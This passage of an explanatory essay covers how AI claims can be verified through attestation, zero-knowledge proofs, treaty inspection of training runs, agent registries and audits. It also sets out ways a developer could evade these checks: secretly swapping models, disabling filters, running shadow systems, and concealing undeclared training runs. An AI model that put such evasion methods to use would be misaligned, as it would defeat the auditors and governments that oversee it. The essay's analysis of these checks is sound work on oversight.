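None of these proofs can show that a provider deleted a customer's documents, because a proof about one calculation can't rule out that another copy exists. Companies address this with trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs inside.

The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The customer's device checks the signature and compares the hash with those of approved programs. If both checks pass, it encrypts the data so that only the sealed environment running that software can read it.

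Apple has used this approach since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the server software and records each version in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. An iPhone sends its data only to servers whose attestation matches a version in the log. Researchers can inspect the software to see whether it keeps data after answering. Google and Meta have since announced similar services.

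Sealed hardware also has far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof. According to *Agent-OSI* (2026), a proposed design for networks of AI programs, attestation typically adds only a short and nearly constant delay to each request. As a third option in the design, a provider can simply sign a log of what it did. Signing adds almost no overhead, but a customer who relies on the log has to trust the provider. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, a log is usually the most a company can show an auditor today, and Amazon's Bedrock service leaves logging of model requests off by default.

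Christoph Schnabl and colleagues applied sealed hardware to safety tests in *Attestable Audits* (2025). A developer may not want to give an auditor its weights, and the auditor may not want the developer to see the test questions in advance. They therefore encrypt the weights and questions, and release the keys only to a sealed environment whose attestation shows that it is running an agreed program. The program runs the test and publishes the score with an attestation, which customers can later use to check that they are using the model that was tested. The researchers built a prototype and tried it on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

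An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe, so someone competent has to read the code. Users also depend on the manufacturer to keep its signing keys secret and to build chips without flaws. Attackers with physical access have defeated this kind of hardware. NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips, lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" and denial of service among the threats that the H100's confidential mode does not cover, as noze notes.

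That exclusion matters more for AI than for most uses. A bank that rents a sealed server mainly worries about other tenants and dishonest staff, but when an AI company makes claims about models in its own data centre, the people with physical access work for the company that customers want to check. Apple tries to reduce this risk by photographing the components in detail before sealing the servers, while an outside observer monitors the process. But Apple also designs the chips and writes the software, so its customers rely on Apple for nearly everything except the inspection of the code.

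Developers may also use attestation to protect models from theft. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs offered what they called "just a sketch" of a system in which hardware measures each stage of a server's startup, and a separate server releases the keys only if every measurement is correct.

### Checking training runs under a treaty

Governments might one day agree not to train models above a certain size without safety tests. Each would then want evidence that the others were complying, but would not want to give inspectors its own most valuable models.

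In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally record a hash of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a full account of each training run, including intermediate copies of the weights. Inspectors would read the hashes from a sample of chips, ask the developer which runs they belonged to, and repeat randomly chosen segments of those runs on machines both sides trusted.

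Suppose a training run has 10,000 segments and the developer has lied about 1% of them. If inspectors repeat 300 randomly chosen segments, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one lie, using 3% of the original run's computation. If the developer has lied about only one segment, the chance is 3%. Spot checks are therefore good at revealing large-scale cheating, such as a run much longer than the developer declared, but could easily miss a brief change that taught the model one dangerous skill. Inspectors also need to allow for rounding differences between machines, and a careful cheat could hide small changes within that allowance.

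Zero-knowledge proofs of the chosen segments would not reveal the weights. But current proofs of fine-tuning are a thousand times slower than the fine-tuning itself, and at that rate, proving 3% of a run would take 30 times as much computing as the run.

These checks cover only the chips that inspectors know about. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues therefore combine six largely independent methods. One relies on security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. A government that defeated the chips' security would still have to get past the monitoring devices and keep its own engineers quiet. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices, and warn that such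 a system would need safeguards against abuse.

Anthropic suggests that inference proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. For example, a data centre allowed to run existing models but not to train new ones could prove that its replies came from approved models. However, as Song says of FlashProve-Next, such a proof shows that the provider holds a valid record of the calculation, not which chips performed it. Inspectors would still have to account for what the data centre's other chips were doing.

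### A blockchain registry for AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and some of them hire and pay other agents. On 29 January 2026 developers launched ERC-8004, also called "Trustless Agents", on Ethereum to help agents that have never dealt with each other decide whether to do business. It has three registries. The first gives each agent an identity and a link to a description of its services, the second collects customer ratings, and the third is for independent checks of an agent's work, which could use sealed hardware or zero-knowledge proofs.

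*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It found more than 173,000 registered agents, but only roughly 12,000 had a valid description and at least one working service (3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base). On Ethereum, nearly half of the registrations came from transactions that created several agents at once, and 1% of the accounts owned 58.5% of the agents.

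The ratings were even less useful. An agent's owner isn't allowed to rate it, but can do so from another account. Faking or ruining an agent's reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base because they seemed to be acting in groups. Once they removed those reviewers' ratings, most of the rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base had no ratings left.

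The researchers inferred this coordination from patterns of behaviour, so they may have flagged some honest reviewers. But the design is weak even if they did. A rating costs only pennies, far less than influence over Bitcoin, and few ratings include evidence that the reviewer used the service. The registry that was supposed to hold stronger evidence was not yet running on any of the three blockchains by the end of the study. Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the people behind the standard and recommended changes for its next version.

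### What each tool can establish

The readiness column describes the position in early December 2026, except for ERC-8004, where the evidence ends in May.

| Claim | Tool | What it proves | Who must still be relied on | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular model wrote this reply | Commitment to the weights and a zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights give this output for this prompt, within the limits each system sets | Whoever says which model the commitment stands for; the authors of the proof software | Prototypes for models of up to 400 billion parameters, at 41 to 95 times the cost of the reply |
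| The model got this score in a safety test | Proofs of each answer, or a test inside sealed hardware | The committed or attested model gave the answers behind the score | The authors of the test; the developer, not to have trained on the questions; the chip maker, if hardware is used | Prototypes |
| The company trained the model on this data | Zero-knowledge proof of training | Training on the committed data produces the committed weights | Whoever vouches for where the data came from | Whole runs for small models; single fine-tuning steps for models of up to 13 billion parameters |
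| The provider does not keep customers' data | Sealed hardware and attestation | A genuine chip reports that it is running a listed program | The chip maker, those who review the program, and anyone with physical access | In commercial use |
| A country is not training forbidden models | Chip records, repeated segments, monitoring devices and whistleblowers | The inspected chips did the work that the developer declared | Chip makers, inspectors, and those who keep count of the chips | Proposals, with many parts not yet built |
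| An unfamiliar AI agent is reliable | ERC-8004 registries | Certain accounts registered the agent and rated it | The reviewers, who may all be one person | In use, but with mostly inactive agents and many suspect ratings |

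## Which lessons from blockchains carry over to AI?

Proofs about AI models use much the same mathematics as the proofs in Tornado Cash and Zcash, so they might fail in the same ways. They might also do better, since an AI company differs from an anonymous network in ways that affect checking. Blockchains' seventeen-year record of bugs, thefts and disputes is the best evidence available of when a check really replaces trust, because AI customers have hardly begun to use proofs.

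### Five conditions for replacing trust

In the blockchain cases, checking replaced trust where five conditions held. The list is a synthesis of those cases, not a published standard, so the same cases can't be used to test it independently.

1. The property has an exact statement. Bob's node can check that a payment hands out no more than it takes in, because that is arithmetic. UMA's voters couldn't check whether Zelenskyy had worn a suit, because nobody had settled what counts as one.
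2. The facts that matter lie inside the system. Signatures and balances are on the blockchain. Rainfall, the origin of a cheese and the state of LayerZero's servers are not, so users needed somebody to report them.
3. Users can see a change of rules coming and refuse it. SegWit2x failed although most miners backed it, because users had months to say no. Drift's customers had no warning before thieves took over as its administrator.
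4. Somebody has the means and a motive to check. Anyone could read The DAO's code before buying its tokens, but few buyers had the skill. Customers of an exchange can check its proof of reserves, but few bother.
5. People can detect a failure and repair it. In 2010 everyone could see the 184 billion extra bitcoins, and they were gone from the record by the next day. Zcash's developers could never fully rule out counterfeit coins, and Tornado Cash's developers could not repair their contracts.

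A system that can be repaired is hard to protect fully against unwelcome changes, because whoever can repair its rules can also rewrite them. Tornado Cash's developers gave up that power, while Arbitrum's council kept it and can move other people's coins. Bitcoin's check that a payment is valid comes closest to meeting all five conditions, but a bug in it that allowed inflation went unnoticed for about a year.

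### Four claims about a model

The same conditions can sort the claims that AI companies make, or that governments may want them to make, about a model M. The entries are judgments and open to dispute:

| Claim | Exact statement | Facts inside the system | Changes visible and refusable | Means and motive to check | Detection and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This answer came from model M" | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
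| "M was trained within a compute limit" | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes, for governments | Partly |
| "Prompts are deleted" | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| "M is safe" | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

A published commitment to the weights specifies exactly which model "model M" is in the first claim, and the calculation needs only the weights, the prompt and a few settings. The weaker entries are those about people, because most customers will never challenge a reply, and those who dislike a new version can keep using the old one only while the developer still sells it. By contrast, a Bitcoin user who rejects a fork at least keeps the old coins.

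The parties to a compute limit have to agree on what counts toward it, such as abandoned trial runs or the compute a larger model used to write training text. Even a proof that a developer had used only a permitted amount of training to get from one set of weights to the final model would not show that the developer had kept to the limit, because the starting weights could have come from an earlier, undeclared run. Inspectors could rule that out by requiring the developer to compute the starting weights from a public random number, but they would still not see any secret runs the developer had used to find the right settings. To detect those, they would have to go back to counting chips. Governments at least have strong reasons to check and can pay specialists to do it. Repairing a violation is harder, because a developer can copy a forbidden model before the inspectors arrive.

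When a company promises to delete prompts, sealed hardware can support only a narrower claim, that the prompt was handled by a listed program that stores nothing. If the hardware fails or somebody gets around it, customers would have almost no way to notice, as with the flaw in COLDCARD. Nobody can take back a leaked document, so penalties and whistleblowers probably matter more for the promise of deletion than for the other claims.

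The claim that a model is safe can't be stated exactly. A developer can prove that a model refused 99% of the requests in a particular test, but people may take this as proof that the model is safe. "Proof of reserves" caused similar confusion, because an exchange could pass the test and still owe more than it owned. Whether a reply does harm also depends on how someone uses it, which no proof about the model's calculation covers.

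### A developer proves that it serves the audited model

The most promising use of these proofs is probably to show that the model on sale is the one that was audited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and auditors test a system for a few weeks and rely heavily on what the company tells them. The next takes months, costs $1 million or more, and includes a statistical comparison to confirm that the audited model is the one in service. The two highest aim to detect deliberate deception and were not yet feasible in January 2026.

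A cryptographic proof could replace the statistical comparison:

1. The auditor tests a model, with proofs or sealed hardware to show that the answers came from the committed weights.
2. The auditor signs a report that links the commitment to the results and a date.
3. The developer sells access to the model and names the same commitment.
4. Customers pick some of the replies they have already received, and the developer has to prove that the committed weights produced them.

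Suppose the developer answers a million requests a day and customers challenge one reply in a thousand at random. If the developer secretly uses a cheaper model for 2% of replies, the chance that a day's 1,000 challenges all miss is 0.98^1000, or about one in 600 million. If it does this for only ten replies a day, the challenges have a 1% chance of catching it on any given day and a 97% chance over a year. But this method can't detect a deal in which a customer secretly buys a version without safeguards, because that customer won't challenge anything.

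Even if every proof passes, the audit may have tested the wrong things. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit at the lowest level can miss abilities that only a skilled tester would bring out. The commitment may also cover too little. Many services combine a model with separate filters that block dangerous requests and replies. If the auditor tested both together but the commitment covers only the model's weights, the developer could switch off the filters and still produce valid proofs.

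The proof also doesn't cover other copies. The developer may use an unrestricted version internally, or run a different model for a government. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a months-long audit at the second level can't detect such "shadow" systems. Their plan for finding them involves surprise inspections, hardware monitoring and rewards for whistleblowers.

Somebody also has to approve updates. According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. If an audit takes three months and the developer replaces the weights every month, the version on sale will never be the one that passed. The developer could hold back new versions until the auditors finish, but that would delay safety fixes. If it approves small changes itself, customers have to trust it again.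 The experience of DAOs suggests a compromise in which the developer can restrict or withdraw a model at once but needs someone else's approval to replace it.

Finally, somebody has to check the proof software. In March 2026, Google researchers announced a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography with fewer resources. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains that Google published a zero-knowledge proof and kept the method secret, so that others could verify the claim without learning how to carry out the attack. The proof showed that a secret circuit, a list of operations for a quantum computer, did the required calculation within stated limits.

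About two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof of a circuit that seemed better than Google's on every measure. It needed 1,164 quantum bits, against 1,175 for Google's smaller design, and apparently never used the most demanding type of operation, which each of Google's circuits used at least 2 million times. Google's verifier accepted the proof. The circuit actually used that operation almost 6 million times and could not have run on a quantum computer. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) traces the false result to mistakes in the program that examined the circuit, while the cryptography worked as designed. Google corrected the program, and the mistakes did not affect its scientific claims.

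Trail of Bits could find the mistakes because Google had published the program with good documentation. The firm concludes that such proofs "redistribute trust", moving it from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers, proof systems and cryptographers. If an AI developer kept its checking program secret, outsiders could not examine it for mistakes, and customers would have little reason to trust the developer's proof more than its word.

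### The same weak points

An auditor's report resembles an oracle. Software can confirm that the auditor signed it, but not that the auditor was competent. Using several auditors helps only if they don't all depend on the same evidence. At Mango Markets, Eisenberg moved the market price itself, so the oracles accurately reported a misleading price. Similarly, if a developer trains a model on a well-known set of test questions, every honest auditor who uses those questions will measure the same inflated score.

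Intermediaries are likely to return as well. Most people will use a model through someone else's application, which would check proofs for them and perhaps display a symbol when the checks pass. They would then be trusting the application, as users of most Ethereum wallets trust the company that supplies the data. The light client Helios showed that software on an ordinary device can check that data, but its slow adoption suggests that for such checks to be widely used in AI, companies would have to turn them on by default.

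Votes carry over less well. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey comparing the two fields, points out that a vote on a blockchain can automatically change a contract's code, but not a model on a company's servers. It suggests making developers put down a deposit, which they would lose if they failed to prove that they had trained a model as voters decided. This might work if voters decided to exclude certain data, but not if they decided that the model should be fair, because nobody could write down what the proof has to show. The deposit would also have to exceed whatever the developer could gain by disobeying, which for a leading model might be billions of dollars.

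Emergency powers over AI models would raise the same problem as on Arbitrum, where the council's power to rescue stolen money led to a court order within two weeks. A developer that can withdraw a dangerous model within an hour can also cut off a critic or an entire country, and governments will know they can ask it to.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Some differences make AI easier to verify. Bitcoin pays miners billions of dollars a year to secure it against anonymous strangers, while leading AI developers are identifiable companies that courts can penalize. If a company falsely signs a statement that a cryptographic commitment corresponds to its audited model, a court can judge that specific statement. Prosecutors in the Mango Markets case had no such statement, because Eisenberg had dealt only with software. A failed proof could also become evidence in court, and the prospect of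 a penalty gives the developer a reason to avoid failing.

*Trust or Check?* (2026) supports this combination with a mathematical model in which users decide how closely to monitor a developer. Developers in the model tend to provide safe systems when monitoring takes relatively few resources and punishment is meaningful. Real companies and customers are more complicated, so the result suggests that easier monitoring and meaningful penalties would help, but it doesn't show how large the penalties should be.

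An inspector can also sample replies on behalf of millions of people, and a government can hire cryptographers, so not every customer has to check. Customers then have to trust the inspector, as Bitcoin purists would object, but by Buterin's measure relying on one honest checker among several is much better than relying on the developer alone. AI software also doesn't have to run forever without an owner. A developer can replace a weak elliptic curve in the next update, which nobody can do for Tornado Cash's deposits.

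Other differences make AI harder to verify. Bitcoin's rules fit into a program, and a block either obeys them or does not. Nobody has written rules for how a model should respond to every request, so much of the behaviour people care about will remain outside any proof.

Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than it first appears. Anyone can search Bitcoin's code and records for unforeseen problems, and David Jaenson found the 2018 inflation bug without knowing that the developers already had. AI developers keep weights, training data and many safety measures private, often for good reasons, as Brundage and colleagues accept. A zero-knowledge proof lets outsiders confirm a chosen statement about secret material, but it doesn't help them find problems outside that statement.

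AI systems also change much faster than Bitcoin's rules. A new type of model may need new proof software, and people then have little time to establish that the software is reliable before the next type of model arrives.

AI can also weaken the cryptography the checks depend on. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed unknown flaws in "long-used, well-studied cryptographic algorithms" among the few things that even their highest level of assurance could not detect. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their cryptographic findings that December. Inspectors may therefore need to assume that the company they are inspecting has the best tool for defeating the inspection.

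### Open networks or professional auditors

*TRUST* (2026) applies the hopes of blockchain advocates to AI almost unchanged. It proposes a network, open to anyone, whose participants deposit money, check AI systems and record the results on a public ledger, so that "Safety is enforced by economics". The blockchain record gives reasons to doubt that this would work. Deposits deter cheating only if others can prove it, and UMA's voters had deposits at stake when they declared that Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal it had not yet made. Payment can also reward the wrong thing, such as predicting what the other checkers will say.

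In February 2026 Buterin said that "don't trust; verify everything" had never been workable because "humans are never actually going to verify all the code ourselves", according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin presents near term vision for Ethereum and AI*. He said language models could now do "the hard part". He also wants people to run models on their own computers. When they pay a provider to run one instead, he wants them to use zero-knowledge payments and hardware attestation so that the provider can't build a profile of them.

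His proposal addresses the shortage of people who can check code, and the search that cost $1.22 per smart contract suggests it is affordable. But a user who asks a model whether code is safe has to trust the model and whoever trained it. Running a downloaded model helps, because its maker can't secretly alter it later, but nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code. Asking several models from different companies would help more, unless they all overlook the same flaw.

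Brundage and colleagues would rely mainly on institutions. They argue that publishing more information can't be enough, because some information has to stay confidential and the rest takes experts to interpret. They want independent auditors with deep access to a company's records and staff, and a supervisory body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want governments to decide which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require their own AI suppliers to carry explicit cover. Most customers lack a motive to check, but an insurer that has to pay for failures would have one.

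Expert audits have failed on blockchains too. Thieves took $128 million from Balancer even though four firms had audited its code. Developers of smart contracts also choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues recognise this conflict of interest and propose limits on moving between auditing jobs and the industry. They also propose looking for other ways to pay auditors. Their proposal also uses cryptography, with cryptographic records of training at the two highest levels and hardware attestation at the top one. They disagree with *TRUST* mainly over whether an open network can replace accredited experts.

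### Taking developers' word about the cryptography

Both approaches need outsiders to know whether the cryptography is sound. In December 2026 the public largely had to take AI developers' word for this, even though the proofs were meant to make trusting those companies unnecessary.

Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithm, withheld the exact dates of their discoveries and said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". The government's reassurance was not independent of the companies' own, since the three agencies behind the statement published by the NSA said they had reached their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies' statement as an attempt to avoid repeating the earlier warnings, which had left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious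 the threat was.

Bitcoin owners reacted immediately to a statement that none of them could check. The price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes and was back near $43,200 by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Four days earlier, it had been near $59,600.

Anthropic's customers are in the most awkward position. Anthropic wrote FlashProve, sells models that a similar tool could one day check, and knows of weaknesses it has not described. FlashProve is probably safe, because it relies on hash functions, as does one of the post-quantum standards that the companies said were unaffected. But outsiders can't examine the unpublished findings, so customers who want to check Anthropic's claims with such a tool must first trust Anthropic's statement that those standards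 are unaffected. Nothing suggests that the company is misleading anyone.

Google had shown a partial alternative in March. Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to back such claims with zero-knowledge proofs, partly because unsupported warnings can themselves damage confidence in a currency. Symbolic Software (2026) called this a reasonable use of zero-knowledge proofs in principle. Gidney, who worked on the paper, describes the proof as a compromise that gave defenders what they needed for planning without helping attackers.

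Anthropic and OpenAI faced a harder choice than Google, whose attack needed a machine that nobody had built and threatened curves that everybody could already name. Naming an algorithm in December might have told rivals where to look. In principle, a company that had broken a curve could prove that it had broken at least one from a list without revealing which. The proof would show outsiders that the danger was real, but the company could produce it only if the attack was practical to carry out. In Gidney's experience, "To keep one secret, you have to keep another."

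Outsiders may also find it harder to look for the weaknesses themselves. The NSA has considered limiting commercial AI users' ability to find flaws in cryptographic algorithms, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were already strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These limits could protect people whose systems still use the weak methods. But they would also undermine part of Buterin's plan, because a model that refuses to attack an algorithm can't do much to test it.

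Soghoian argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them speak, and that NIST should represent it publicly because much of the field distrusts the NSA. He adds that the experts sworn to secrecy risk losing access to more information if they talk. Under his proposal, the public would still have to trust experts, but there would be more of them, and they would have less reason to protect the companies.

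Moving quickly to new algorithms requires some trust as well. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the agency's advice because the replacement algorithms are all relatively new. An AI developer could hedge by supplying two proofs of the same reply, based on unrelated mathematics. A cheat would then have to break both, but the developer would have to produce two proofs, and even one takes far more computation than the reply.
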